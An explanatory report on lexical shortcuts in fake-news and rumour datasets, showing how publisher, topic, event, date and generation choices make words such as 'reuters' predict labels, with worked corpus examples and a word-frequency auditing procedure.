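# Lexical shortcuts in fake-news datasets: how class-specific words let classifiers score well without judging truth

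## What a fake-news classifier should learn, and when a word is a shortcut

Fake-news detection is the task of deciding, usually by computer and at scale, whether a news text is false or fabricated. Most research treats it as text classification. Researchers use a corpus of texts labeled "fake" or "real" to train a classifier, a program that assigns one of the two labels to a text. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, points out that much of this work reports accuracies above 99%, although deciding whether a claim is true generally takes evidence from outside the text.

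*A Classifier That Reads No Articles Still Hits F1 = 1.000* describes a simple model trained on a corpus whose real stories all came from the news agency Reuters. The word that pushed the model most strongly towards "real" was "reuters", so a story that names the agency gets a strong push in that direction, whatever it claims. Among the words that pushed it most towards "fake" were "image" and "getty", which look like leftovers of photo credits. In *The underlying data set is flawed*, a forum note about the data behind a public fake-news detector, OliP reports that a rule checking only for "reuters" is right 99% of the time.

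### How the classifiers work and how to read their scores

Researchers divide the corpus into training texts, from which the classifier learns its rule, and test texts, which they hold back for scoring. They usually make this split at random, so both parts share publishers, topics and wording. A high score is therefore good evidence that the rule works on more texts of the same kind, but not that it works on other kinds.

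The simplest classifiers count words. A unigram is a single word counted on its own. A bag-of-words model represents an article by its word counts and ignores word order, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" come out identical. Many pipelines also drop stop words, the very common function words such as "the" and "of". A linear model then assigns each word a weight. To label an article, it multiplies each count by its weight, adds the results and checks whether the total is above or below a cut-off. Positive weights push the label towards "fake". In the Reuters case, the weight was about −17.4 for "reuters" and about +12.4 for "image".

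A transformer is a neural network that processes each word using the words around it as context. BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT are transformers pretrained on large amounts of general text. Fine-tuning continues that training on the labelled corpus so that the network learns to output "fake" or "real". This takes little compute. Verma fine-tuned DistilBERT, which has roughly 66 million weights, on 27,177 articles in about six minutes on a laptop's graphics card. A fine-tuned transformer can represent negation and word order, which a bag of words mostly cannot, but whether it uses them depends on whether they help it predict the labels.

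Accuracy is the share of test texts that get the right label. Precision (P) is the share of texts labelled fake that really are fake, and recall (R) is the share of fake texts that the classifier catches. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR/(P + R), so it is low whenever either is low. Verma's best linear model caught 3,536 fake articles, missed 44 and wrongly flagged 24 real ones, so precision was 0.993, recall 0.988 and F1 0.9905.

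F1 should be reported alongside a baseline. On a test set that is half fake, a rule that calls everything fake has an accuracy of 0.50 but an F1 of about 0.67, which can look respectable. F1 also depends on the mix of classes. If Verma's model kept the same error rates on a stream where one story in a hundred was fake, its precision would fall to about 0.64 and its F1 to about 0.77, because the few real stories it wrongly flags would make up a large share of everything it flags.

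Average precision doesn't require choosing a cut-off, because it measures how well the model ranks fake texts above real ones across all possible cut-offs. A random ranking scores roughly the share of fake texts in the test set. A related measure, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen fake text ranks above a randomly chosen real one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

### What the labels record

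People want a fake-news classifier to distinguish false content from true, but the labels often record something easier to collect. Francis (2024), in *Variation between credible and non-credible news across topics*, built a corpus of 41,172 articles and labelled each one by its publisher, using outlet ratings from three media-monitoring organisations. Reuters and the New York Times were classed as credible, and Breitbart and the satirical Beaverton as non-credible. This is a reasonable way to study how two groups of outlets write. But an accurate report from a low-rated outlet counts as non-credible, and a classifier can do well by recognising where a text comes from and the wording habits that go with it.

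Labels can also correlate with topic. Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) found in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* that nearly every tweet in the TruthSeeker2023 corpus that mentions a politician is labeled "false", and only those that mention Trump show some variation. Tweets that contain "marijuana" or "wealth" are always labeled "true". A model trained on this corpus can score well by learning to label political tweets "false".

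Better labels would not fully solve the problem, because a text often lacks the information a reader needs to judge it. Thibault and colleagues give the example "The senator said the earth is flat", which nobody can check without knowing which senator. They had eight experts judge 1,230 claims from 29 datasets, and built an AI annotator to judge several thousand more. The experts and the AI annotator all found that at least half of the claims cannot be properly assessed without searching for evidence. In most of the datasets, more than a quarter of the claims could not be checked even with web search. The AI annotator judged longer texts more checkable, since they carry more context. But a fluent fabrication about a named minister on a named day is easy to check, and its wording may still not show that it is false.

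### Shortcut learning and its precedent in language inference

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to harder conditions, such as real use. Both shortcuts and the intended solution fit the training data and pass a test on held-back data of the same kind, but only the intended solution keeps working when the data change. Telling them apart therefore requires a shifted test rather than a random split. For fake news, this means testing on texts whose publishers, topics, period or corpus differ from those in training.

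"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network trained to sort pictures of stars and moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network learned to use position instead of shape, so it did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing when the shapes moved. The paper also describes a case closer to fake news, in which a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, and combined that with how common pneumonia was there. The Reuters classifier similarly uses an agency's name to recognise the publisher and predicts the label that is common for that publisher.

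The same problem had already appeared in natural language inference, where a model must decide whether a premise sentence implies a hypothesis sentence, contradicts it or leaves it open. The answer should depend on both sentences. But Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses only, and it correctly labelled 67% of one large dataset, SNLI, and about 53% of another, MultiNLI. Always choosing the most common label gets 34–35%. The clues came from the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses. When asked for a contradiction, they often used "nobody", "no" or "never".

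The leak also inflated the scores of stronger models. The best of the three systems that Gururangan and colleagues re-tested scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, but 72.7% on the examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. That is still far above chance, so the systems had learned something besides the clues.

The pattern persists with newer models. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports the same kind of leak in inference data written by language models, so replacing crowd workers with models does not remove it. In *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" are still the top cues for contradiction in a hypothesis-only model. A hypothesis-only classifier is a weak probe, meaning a model that is deliberately simple or sees only part of the input,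 used to measure how easy the labels are to guess.

For misinformation, *Truth over Tricks* (2025) makes the parallel argument that detectors often rely on sentiment, source or style instead of factual authenticity.

### Which words count as shortcuts

A class-specific word is markedly more common in one class of a corpus than in the other. It is a lexical shortcut if, alone or with other words, it predicts the label in that corpus but would not predict truth outside it. Researchers can identify class-specific words by counting, but to call one a shortcut they must also make a claim about texts outside the corpus, and they disagree about how to justify that claim.

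*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) takes the strictest position. It argues that in tasks meant to require understanding language, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. In a two-class problem, the probability of either label given any one word should therefore be exactly 0.5. Its example is "amazing" in film reviews. The word is associated with praise, but a competent reader knows that it also appears in sarcasm and after "not", and does not judge a review by that word alone.

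They also explain why real corpora drift away from 0.5. A collector might draw examples from a balanced pool but, whenever "amazing" turns up in a negative review, put the example back with probability r and draw again. Among the examples with "amazing", the share of positive ones then settles at 1/(2 − r), which is one half when r is zero and two thirds when r is one half. Collecting more data in the same way leaves this bias in place and makes it easier to detect, so tests find more artefacts in bigger corpora. In SNLI their statistical test flagged "nobody", as expected, but also "for" and "to".

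That last result is a reason to hesitate, because in a corpus of forty thousand news articles, a test this sensitive would presumably flag much of the common vocabulary, and an auditor would still have to decide which words matter. Gardner and colleagues, whose rule is about testing linguistic competence, concede that "amazing" is useful if the goal is only to classify film reviews accurately.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that a word can be informative about a label without being spurious. In a corpus where reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" in the sentence "the pizza was amazing" predict a positive label. Changing "pizza" to "movie" keeps the sentiment the same, but changing "amazing" to "greasy" flips it. Eisenstein calls a label counterfactually invariant to a word when changing the word does not change the label. A correlation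 is a concern when the word predicts the label but the label is invariant to the word.

In a small grammar that generates reviews of pizza or sushi, a pizza review is positive with probability (1 + α)/2, where α lies between −1 and 1. At α = 0.5, 75% of pizza reviews are positive, so a classifier could learn to treat "pizza" as a sign of praise. Among diners who prefer sushi, α could be −0.5, and that rule would be wrong for 75% of pizza reviews. A rule based on "delicious" would fail as badly only if the word changed its meaning.

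Eisenstein also shows that a word can affect a sentence's meaning without predicting its label on its own. If writers negate exactly half of their positive and half of their negative sentences, neither "wasn't" nor "delicious" predicts anything alone, though changing either one flips the meaning. Single words are all uninformative only under that kind of perfect balance, which real text almost never has. So a word must correlate with the label to be spurious, but correlation alone is never enough, and identifying spurious words also takes knowledge of the task. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) similarly separates words that are irrelevant to the label from words that the label depends on, and argues that the second kind is more common in language tasks.

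Nearly every single-word correlation with falsehood is suspect by both Eisenstein's standard and Gardner's. "Amazing" helps to make a review positive, but hardly any word helps to make a news report false. Replacing "said" with "stated", or deleting the agency's name, leaves the report exactly as true as before. Inserting "not" can make a true report false or a false one true.

Stylistic words can be legitimate evidence when the label describes how an article is written. In *A Stylometric Inquiry into Hyperpartisan and Fake News*, Potthast, Kiesel and colleagues (2017) studied 1,627 articles from nine publishers, which BuzzFeed journalists had fact-checked claim by claim. They used stylistic features such as stop words, parts of speech and readability scores, and kept the publishers in the test data out of training so the classifier could not succeed by recognising an outlet. Style separated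 hyperpartisan (extremely one-sided) articles from mainstream ones with an F1 of 0.78, compared with 0.66 for labelling every article hyperpartisan. A classifier trained without left-wing articles still labelled 74% of them correctly, which suggests that left-wing and right-wing hyperpartisan articles share a style.

Separating fake articles from real ones was harder. Within the hyperpartisan articles, the best F1 for the fake class was 0.46, below the 0.56 from labelling every article fake. The sample is small, with 299 fake articles from a single week of the 2016 US campaign. "Fake" there includes stories that mix true and false, because the journalists soon found a two-way split infeasible. Still, wording looks like a fair signal of partisanship but a poor signal of falsehood.

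An auditor can test each word by asking whether it would still predict the label among texts from the same publisher, on the same topic and from the same period. The rest of this report uses this test, which rests on a point in *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) that a spurious correlation needs some further factor that is informative about both the text and the label. In news corpora, that factor is usually publisher, topic or date. "Reuters" fails the test, and so does a politician's name in TruthSeeker2023. A sensational adjective might pass if outlets use it more in the stories they invent than in the ones they report. It would then be a fair but weak clue, even though using the word doesn't make a story false.

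Fixing the topic matters because the wording differences between credible and non-credible news vary by topic. Francis found that credible news was clearly more narrative than non-credible news on the economy, but slightly less narrative on health. However, if false stories do cluster on some topics, a test that fixes the topic discards real information about where to look, and someone who only wants to order a queue for human checkers may prefer to keep it.

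*SoK* (2023), a review of machine learning for misinformation detection, gives an example of a whole classifier failing the test. The classifier was run on New York Times and Reuters stories, including versions altered to be untrue. It labelled 73.5% of the untrue New York Times stories true and all of the true Reuters stories false. Within either publisher's set, it could not effectively tell true stories from untrue ones.

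Many corpora contain no texts that share a publisher but differ in truth, because all their real stories come from one set of publishers and all their fake stories from another, as in the Reuters case. Verma notes that a rule based on provenance then fits the training data as well as one based on content, and the classifier learns whichever is easier to extract. Counting words within such a corpus cannot separate the effect of the publisher from that of truth, so an auditor needs texts from outside it or knowledge of how the outlets write.

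## How class-specific words get into labelled corpora

Checking articles one at a time is slow and takes expertise, so people who build fake-news corpora usually label articles by the outlet's reputation or a fact-checker's verdict, or they write the false stories themselves. Each method introduces its own class-specific words, and an auditor who knows how a corpus was built can often guess many of them before counting any words. Six causes of class-specific words are common, and one corpus often has several.

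### Each class comes from different publishers

Verma audited the ISOT corpus, named after the University of Victoria's Information Security and Object Technology laboratory. It contains 21,417 real articles from Reuters and 23,481 fake ones from other websites. Haroon (2026) writes in *When Benchmarks Mislead* that Wikipedia and the US fact-checking organisation PolitiFact had flagged those websites.

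News agency stories usually open with a dateline, which gives a city and then the agency's name in brackets. Verma found the name Reuters in 99.21% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones, so about 170 real articles lack it and about nine fake ones have it. The count seems to cover only the bracketed form "(Reuters)", so it may miss fake articles that mention the agency in passing. Counting the bare word as well would show whether it does.

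Each article also has a subject label. Real articles are labelled politicsNews (11,272 articles) or worldnews (10,145). Fake articles are labelled News (9,050), politics (6,841), left-news (4,459), Government News (1,570), US_News (783) or Middle-east (778). The two classes share no labels, although "politicsNews" and "politics" presumably cover much the same topic. If a researcher joins the subject to the article text before training, "politicsnews" becomes a word that marks more than half of the real articles and none of the fake ones.

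Deleting the agency's name removes only the most obvious trace of the source. After Verma did so, the words that pushed a linear model hardest towards "real" included "said", "factbox" and the names of weekdays. Those that pushed it hardest towards "fake" included "video", "watch" and leftover photo credits. Reuters reporters attribute statements and give the day, and websites embed videos, whether or not the story is true. Verma also counted 835 fake articles with bodies shorter than 50 characters and 6,026 duplicate bodies, compared with 1 and 225 among the real articles. Each duplicate adds to the counts of the same words, so a few repeated articles can make a rare word look typical of the fake class.

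House style can even link different forms of one person's name to different classes. Murayama, Wakamiya and Aramaki (2021), in *Mitigation of Diachronic Bias in Fake News Detection Dataset*, listed the two-word phrases most associated with each label in four corpora. In Horne17, which has 251 articles about the 2016 US presidential election, 94% of the occurrences of "mr. trump" are in real articles. The phrase most associated with fake articles is "donald trump". Only 42% of its occurrences are in fake articles, but that is more than the fake class's share of the text. This is probably because some newspapers, such as the New York Times, use courtesy titles and most websites don't.

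Publishers also differ in how long their articles are. Haroon describes an extreme case in Ax-to-Grind, a corpus of 10,083 Urdu articles. The real ones come from the websites of newspapers and news channels, and the fake ones from fact-checking portals and social media captions. Fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35. That difference alone can make ordinary words look class-specific. If a word makes up 1% of the words in both classes and is scattered at random, a fake article of average length has about a 69% chance of containing it, and a real one about 30%. An auditor who counts how many articles contain each word, instead of measuring its rate per thousand words, would wrongly flag much of the common vocabulary.

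Researchers still build corpora this way. For *Too Good to Be True?*, Gambarra, Jerônimo and Campelo (2025) collected 184 English news texts, taking the true ones from outlets such as Reuters and BBC News and the fake ones from fact-checking sites such as Snopes. They used the texts to question language models, not to train a classifier, so the difference in sources matters less there. It would matter a great deal if someone trained a classifier on the same texts.

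### Sites pass their labels on to every article

The NELA-GT corpora contain articles collected directly from news sites, with labels taken from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates outlets. The 2019 edition has about 1.18 million articles from 261 sources. In *Fake News Detection Strategies under Dataset Bias*, Kishi, Arima and Iyatomi (2026) dropped the sources with mixed or missing ratings and gave each remaining article its publisher's rating, which produced 445,655 "real" and 125,999 "fake" articles. More than half a million labels therefore depend on at most 261 ratings of whole outlets.

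Zhou, Elfardy and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Biases in Unreliable News Detection Datasets*, give an example of how labelling articles by their source can go wrong. In September 2018 the Daily Mail reported that Roy Moore, a failed candidate for the US Senate, was suing the comedian Sacha Baron Cohen for $95 million for allegedly tricking him into appearing on a television programme. Media Bias/Fact Check rates the Daily Mail "Low" for factual reporting, so the article is labelled "unreliable". But Zhou and colleagues judge the article itself reliable, and they found very similar content that day on sites with high ratings, such as the BBC's.

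A classifier trained on both versions gets the same names and the same lawsuit with opposite labels. Only differences between the Daily Mail's wording and the BBC's can help it predict those labels. If it correctly classified both reports as true, one of those predictions would count as an error in training.

Labelling by site takes little enough work to cover a million articles. Zhou and colleagues also point out that taking everything an outlet publishes largely avoids the bias from fact-checkers choosing what to check. But Kishi and colleagues thought site-level labels too unreliable to use NELA-GT for testing models trained on other corpora.

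The same problem arises on social media. Fakeddit is a corpus of about a million Reddit posts, and Zhou and colleagues class its labels as site-level too. In a linear model of its text, the five words weighted most strongly towards "reliable" were "psbattle", "says", "sues", "accused" and "sells". Those weighted most strongly towards "unreliable" were "clicks", "colorized", "2018", "2019" and "mrw". "PsBattle" is a tag that members of an image-editing forum put at the start of their titles, and "mrw" is short for "my reaction when". Words like these probably indicate which forum a post came from but give very little evidence of whether it is true.

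### Fact-checkers choose what to check

FakeNewsNet avoids the Daily Mail problem because its labels come from fact-checkers who judged individual stories, at PolitiFact and at GossipCop, a site that checked celebrity news. But fact-checkers don't pick stories at random. When Zhou and colleagues trained a linear model on the titles, the strongest words for "unreliable" were "trump", "brad", "pitt", "jenner" and a misspelt "jennifer". The strongest for "reliable" were "season", "at", "2018", "the" and "awards".

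Zhou and colleagues attribute this to selection. Most of the unreliable articles in FakeNewsNet have clickbait titles that mention celebrities, while titles from reliable sources mention fewer celebrities and use more varied words. A fact-checker has reason to check a false rumour about Brad Pitt, but probably not an accurate report that his film has opened. If a dataset consisted of every article about Pitt that one magazine published in a year, his name wouldn't help predict which ones were false.

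Class-specific words also depend on the field that the fact-checkers cover. Kishi and colleagues used a classifier to sort articles by topic and found that FakeNewsNet is mostly entertainment, while ISOT and NELA-GT-2019 are mostly politics. The same phrase can even be more common in real articles in one corpus and in fake articles in another. The Celebrity corpus has 500 articles with GossipCop verdicts, and Murayama and colleagues found that 90% of its occurrences of "i think" are in real articles. In Horne17, the election corpus, 68% of the phrase's occurrences are in fake articles.

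In Celebrity, 88% of the occurrences of "an insider" and 90% of those of "insider told" are in fake articles. An anonymous source is a real reason for doubt, so "insider" could be a fair clue that would still separate fake from real articles within one magazine. But GossipCop may have looked especially for anonymously sourced stories, in which case the word partly reflects its choice of what to check. The counts alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

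Retrieval can also add noise. FakeNewsNet was compiled by using Google to find the original article for each verdict, and Google may return a different page. Zhou and colleagues found an article about celebrities' reactions to a truck attack in New York that was labelled "unreliable", even though it shows the tweets it quotes. They suspect a search error. If they are right, the words of an accurate article are in the fake class.

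Collectors may also use words to decide a text's class. *From Scarcity to Capability* (2025) describes a corpus of about 60,000 Bangla articles, in which the fake ones came mostly through two fact-checking sites. Its builders used keywords such as "rumor", "hoax" and "viral news" to help categorise the articles. If a keyword influenced the labels, the builders themselves made it class-specific.

### One event supplies many posts with the same label

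Keywords matter more in corpora of tweets. *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks* (Wu and Hooi, 2022) examines Twitter15, Twitter16 and PHEME, three corpora that researchers use to train rumour detectors. To build such corpora, collectors choose a newsworthy event, often from a fact-checking site, search Twitter for keywords from the claim about it, and keep the influential posts. Most of the keywords are neutral names of people, places or things. In Twitter15 and Twitter16, every post about an event gets the event's label, whereas annotators labelled each PHEME post separately.

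The largest event in Twitter15 is the death of the actor Paul Walker, with 80 posts, all labelled "true". Of these, 78 contain "paul walker", and the name becomes a nearly perfect sign of the "true" label because the collectors searched for it. *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection* (Pelrine, Danovitch and Rabbany, 2021) found that "steve" is extremely strongly associated with "false" in Twitter16. This is because one false tweet about Steve Jobs's adoption appears there in 12 exact copies and 5 near-copies.

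Several datasets contain many posts about the same event. Twitter15 has 1,490 posts about 298 events, and Twitter16 has 818 posts about 182. In both, events with more than five posts that share keywords account for over 70% of the corpus. Wu and Hooi's sample of PHEME has 973 posts about only nine events, and 96% of the posts are about the five largest. The number of independent examples is therefore much closer to the number of events than to the number of posts. A random split puts posts about the same event in both the training and the test texts.

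Labelling whole events also produces wrong labels. The fact-checking site Snopes rated a claim about Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 false because someone had fabricated the image. The collectors' search also picked up a tweet that linked to a genuine Reuters photograph, apparently because it shared keywords such as "photo" with the claim. That tweet was also labelled false.

Wu and Hooi measured how much models depend on event-specific cues by keeping every event entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. They ran eight existing models 20 times each. On Twitter16, the best accuracy fell from 90.2% to 44.3%. The corpus has four labels of roughly equal size, so guessing gets about 25%. On PHEME, accuracies fell from 58–69% to 37–43%. Wu and Hooi suggest that models score higher on Twitter15 and Twitter16 under the usual split because those corpora tie each event to one label.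 In PHEME, two posts about the same event can have different labels, so an event's name is a weaker clue to the label.

### The classes come from different times

Twitter builds each tweet's ID number from the time of posting, so the first digits show roughly when it was posted. Pelrine and colleagues used this to check whether the classes in a corpus come from different periods. They trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, on only the first two or three digits of each ID. With two digits, the model identified the "non-rumour" class in Twitter15 with an F1 of 0.994. With three, its average F1 across the four classes was 0.80, where random guessing would get about 0.25.

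The likely cause is the way the corpus came together. Wu and Hooi report that the builders of Twitter15 and Twitter16 merged tweets from several earlier collections, and added news from verified media accounts, to balance the classes. Each collection has its own dates. Because public conversation changes, dates leave words behind. Pelrine and colleagues counted the tweets that mention the two main candidates in the 2016 US presidential election:

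| Label | Twitter15: "Clinton" | Twitter15: "Trump" | Twitter16: "Clinton" | Twitter16: "Trump" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| False | 0 | 0 | 17 | 18 |
| Unverified | 22 | 30 | 17 | 39 |
| Non-rumour | 6 | 14 | 8 | 6 |

Either name lets a model rule out "true" in both corpora and also "false" in Twitter15. Pelrine and colleagues interpret the names as clues to the date. The choice of events could produce the same counts, and the table doesn't show which explanation is right.

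The effect is weaker in other corpora. Two digits of the ID gave an F1 of 0.77 on the PolitiFact part of FakeNewsNet and 0.66 on the GossipCop part, compared with 0.50 for guessing. On WNUT-2020, a corpus of tweets about COVID-19, the digits did no better than guessing, so collectors can avoid the problem.

Articles have no such ID, but their publication dates can show the same gap. In ISOT, 2,926 fake articles, about one in eight, were published outside the date range of the real articles. Any name that was in the news only on those days can appear only in the fake class. *Is Less Really More?* (2025) describes a corpus with a similar risk. Its fake articles come from a set that Kaggle, a data-science website, released during the 2016 election cycle. Its real articles are from 2015 or 2016, and the builder found them through AllSides, a site that sorts news by political leaning. If most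 of the fake articles date from the campaign, words from its last months will be associated with the fake class.

A corpus's dates can create class-specific words even when both classes cover the same period. Murayama and colleagues use the term diachronic bias for links between particular people and a label that hold only for a time. In their selection from MultiFC, a collection of fact-checked headlines from 2007 to 2015, 69% of the occurrences of "barack obama" are in fake headlines. In a corpus of COVID-19 posts from 2020, 98% of the occurrences of "donald trump" are in fake posts. Both men were president at the time and drew false claims. A classifier trained on either corpus learns to associate that president's name with "fake", but this doesn't help it with claims about the next president. In all four corpora they studied, people's names tended to go with "fake" and common phrases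 with "real".

An auditor can find a time gap between the two classes by comparing their dates. Finding diachronic bias requires texts from a later period, because the bias can exist even when the dates match perfectly.

### Someone writes one class to order

Collectors who cannot find enough false stories sometimes have people write them. According to *Fake News Classification in Urdu* (2025), journalists wrote false versions of real articles for UrduFake2021, keeping a journalistic tone. This keeps the topics of the two classes similar, which removes one cause of class-specific words. But a few hired writers produced the whole fake class, so a classifier can learn to recognise it by their writing habits. The same paper describes another corpus, UFN2021, whose builders machine-translated fake news from English. A classifier could then use typical translation errors to identify a text's source.

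Language models now do much of the work of preparing labelled texts. *BharatGather* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) is a corpus of 14,646 English-language records about festivals, protests and other mass gatherings in India, drawn mostly from fact-checking sites. For 8,323 of the records, the model Qwen3-32B extracted two short statements from a fact-check. The claim being checked became a text labelled "false", and the fact that the fact-checker established became a text labelled "true".

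The "true" texts summarise what a journalist concluded after an investigation, while the "false" texts summarise what someone posted online, so phrases that report the result of a check are presumably more common among the "true" texts. Another 360 records, all labelled "true", summarise videos from established news channels.

Qwen3-32B also wrote 3,595 more records. For true records, the prompt required a paraphrase that kept every name, date and number exactly. For false ones, it required two or three distortions from a fixed list, such as replacing specific dates with vague times, dropping words that express uncertainty, exaggerating numbers slightly and using stronger emotional language. A program then checked that each text overlapped with its source by a set amount (0.65 to 0.92 for the false texts). Bramhecha and colleagues hope that this makes the false texts hard to recognise from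 their wording. The check keeps most of the words the same, but the words that change do so in the same few ways in thousands of records, so an exact date becomes a sign of "true" and "recently" could become a sign of "false".

Bramhecha and colleagues don't give word lists for each class, so the size of this effect is unknown. They acknowledge a high degree of lexical separation between the true and false texts. This may come more from the pairs of claims and facts than from the rewritten texts, since there are more than twice as many pairs.

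Language models also have a recognisable style, so if a model writes only the fake class, a classifier can learn to detect the model. *Many Ways to Be Fake* (2026) notes that newer corpora include fake news that language models wrote or edited, so this risk is growing. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) cites 2023 research in which detectors flagged fake news from language models more readily than fake news from people, and also labelled real news "fake" after a model had paraphrased it without changing the facts.

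### Why training cannot separate truth from provenance

Verma offers an argument that accounts for the ISOT case exactly and for the others to varying degrees. Treat each document as a pair (s, c). Here s is its provenance signature, meaning the style, formatting and editorial habits of its publisher, and c is the content that bears on whether it is true. Let y be the label. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

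I(s; y) = H(y) − H(y | s)

H(y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing s, and H(y | s) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Both are in bits, and a label with two equally common values has an uncertainty of one bit. Verma's claim is that

I_bench(s; y) ≫ I_dep(s; y)

where "bench" stands for the corpus and "dep" for the texts a detector would meet in use. In words, the publisher's style reveals far more about the label inside the corpus than it does outside.

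The left-hand side can be large, as it is in ISOT. The two classes are nearly equal in size, so H(y) is about 0.998 bits. Verma's percentages imply that knowing whether an article contains the agency's name leaves about 0.035 bits of uncertainty about its class. That feature alone therefore supplies about 0.96 of the 0.998 bits available.

A rule that classifies articles by publisher can fit a corpus as well as a rule that classifies them by truth. If no publisher appears in both classes and every label is correct, the two rules make the same predictions on the corpus, so any training objective that compares predictions with labels gives them the same score. Using a larger model or adding more articles from the same publishers would not help, because the rules would still agree on every article. Only a false Reuters story labelled fake or a true story from a flagged site labelled true could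 separate them, and ISOT has neither.

NELA-GT labels articles by site, so an accurate Daily Mail report is labelled "unreliable". A classifier that labels articles by their accuracy gets this report wrong and one that labels them by publisher gets it right, so training on NELA-GT favours the second.

The argument also applies to other causes if s stands for whatever the collectors tied to the label. In Twitter15, s is the event, since no event has posts with two different labels. In ISOT, it is also the date, for fake articles published outside the real articles' date range. In the rewritten part of BharatGather, it is the instruction given to the language model. The argument fits FakeNewsNet less well, because a celebrity's name can appear in both classes. A classifier that relies on "pitt" therefore makes errors in training, which push it somewhat toward better features. The more such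 counterexamples the corpus contains, the stronger this push is.

Provenance has some value outside a corpus, which is consistent with Verma's inequality. Wu and Hooi found that most publishers in Twitter15 post tweets of only one label, and they built a detector that combines each publisher's posts to learn its style. On events absent from training, it beat the best competing models by about 14% in accuracy on average. A publisher's record is reasonable evidence when the same publishers keep posting, but much weaker evidence about a new outlet or one that copies the style of Reuters.

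The argument also has a gap, which Verma partly concedes. It shows that the corpus cannot favour the truth rule, but a pretrained model has knowledge from other data, which might lead it to favour that rule. Verma tested one transformer with one training recipe and does not claim that no model could learn about truth from ISOT. But if a model did, its score on a random split of ISOT could not show it, because a model that only recognised Reuters would score just as well.

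## Comparing the most frequent words of each class with those of the whole corpus

An auditor can look for class-specific words with a top-frequency comparison, which sets the most frequent words of the fake class, the real class and the whole corpus side by side. Corpus linguists, who study language through large collections of text, have long compared frequency lists in this way. Rayson and Potts, in *Analysing keyword lists*, call the approach conceptually simple and very widely used.

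Linguists who compare two corpora usually want to know about one difference, such as genre or region. In *Simple maths for keywords*, Kilgarriff warns that any two corpora also differ in many other ways, and that these may dominate the keyword list. Kilgarriff adds that such lists are therefore good for finding out what a corpus is like. An auditor of a fake-news dataset wants to know this. If "fake" and "real" texts differ mainly in which websites they come from, the lists are likely to show it.

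### The steps, and the choices they involve

1. Set the test texts aside and work only on the training texts.
2. Normalise the text: put it in lower case and decide what to do with punctuation, links and hashtags.
3. Remove stop words.
4. Count the remaining words in the fake texts, in the real texts and in both together.
5. Take the k most frequent words from each count and lay the three lists side by side.
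6. Mark the words that are in only one of the two class lists.
7. Read some of the texts that contain each marked word.

Setting aside the test texts before counting matters because auditors use the word lists to decide what to delete or collect again. If the lists include counts from the test texts, those decisions are fitted to the test texts, and the later score is no longer a fair test. Verma followed the same rule when building a classifier's vocabulary, since even the number of test texts that contain a word is information about the test set. Someone who only wants to describe a corpus, without training anything on it, can count all of it.

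Published lists usually have 10 to 20 words, which makes them easy to read, but the cut-off is arbitrary because the tenth word may occur only once more than the eleventh. A word can therefore be missing from one class's list even though it is nearly as common there as in the other class. Repeating the comparison with k = 50 or 100 is an easy check, except in a small class, where a list that long includes words that occur only a few times.

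Stop words would fill most of the top places if they were kept, but removing them can also delete informative words. *Fightin’ Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008) compared Democratic and Republican speeches on abortion in the US Senate. A standard stop list would have deleted "her", which almost certainly carries political meaning in that debate. In a fake-news corpus, "you" might separate chatty websites from news agencies. Classifiers can use these words too. When Verma kept the stop words in the ISOT corpus, a linear model had an F1 of 0.983, compared with 0.981 without them. The reason to remove stop words is therefore to make the lists readable, and it makes sense to look at a version that includes them as well.

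### A worked case: 10,700 posts about COVID-19

For *Fighting an Infodemic* (2020), Patwa, Sharma and colleagues collected 5,600 real and 5,100 fake English-language posts about COVID-19. The real ones are tweets from 14 official or verified accounts, such as those of the World Health Organization (WHO), the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Indian Council of Medical Research. A person read each tweet and marked it "real" if it contained useful information, such as numbers, dates or government policies. The fake ones came mostly from fact-checking sites such as PolitiFact, Snopes and Boomlive, and from social media. A 2021 competition then used the corpus, so several teams have analysed the same posts.

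Patwa and colleagues published the ten most frequent words in each class and in the whole corpus, after removing stop words. The last column of this table shows which class lists also contain each whole-corpus word.

| Rank | Fake | Real | Whole corpus | Also in the list for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | coronavirus | covid19 | covid19 | both |
| 2 | covid19 | cases | cases | real |
| 3 | people | new | coronavirus | fake |
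| 4 | will | tests | new | both |
| 5 | new | number | people | both |
| 6 | trump | total | tests | real |
| 7 | says | people | number | real |
| 8 | video | reported | will | fake |
| 9 | vaccine | confirmed | deaths | neither |
| 10 | virus | states | total | real |

The two class lists share only "covid19", "people" and "new", so each has seven words that the other lacks. Five of the fake class's seven ("trump", "says", "video", "vaccine" and "virus") and three of the real class's ("reported", "confirmed" and "states") are missing from the whole-corpus list. "Deaths" is in the whole-corpus list but in neither class list, probably because it ranked just below tenth among the real posts and was common enough among the fake ones to make up the difference.

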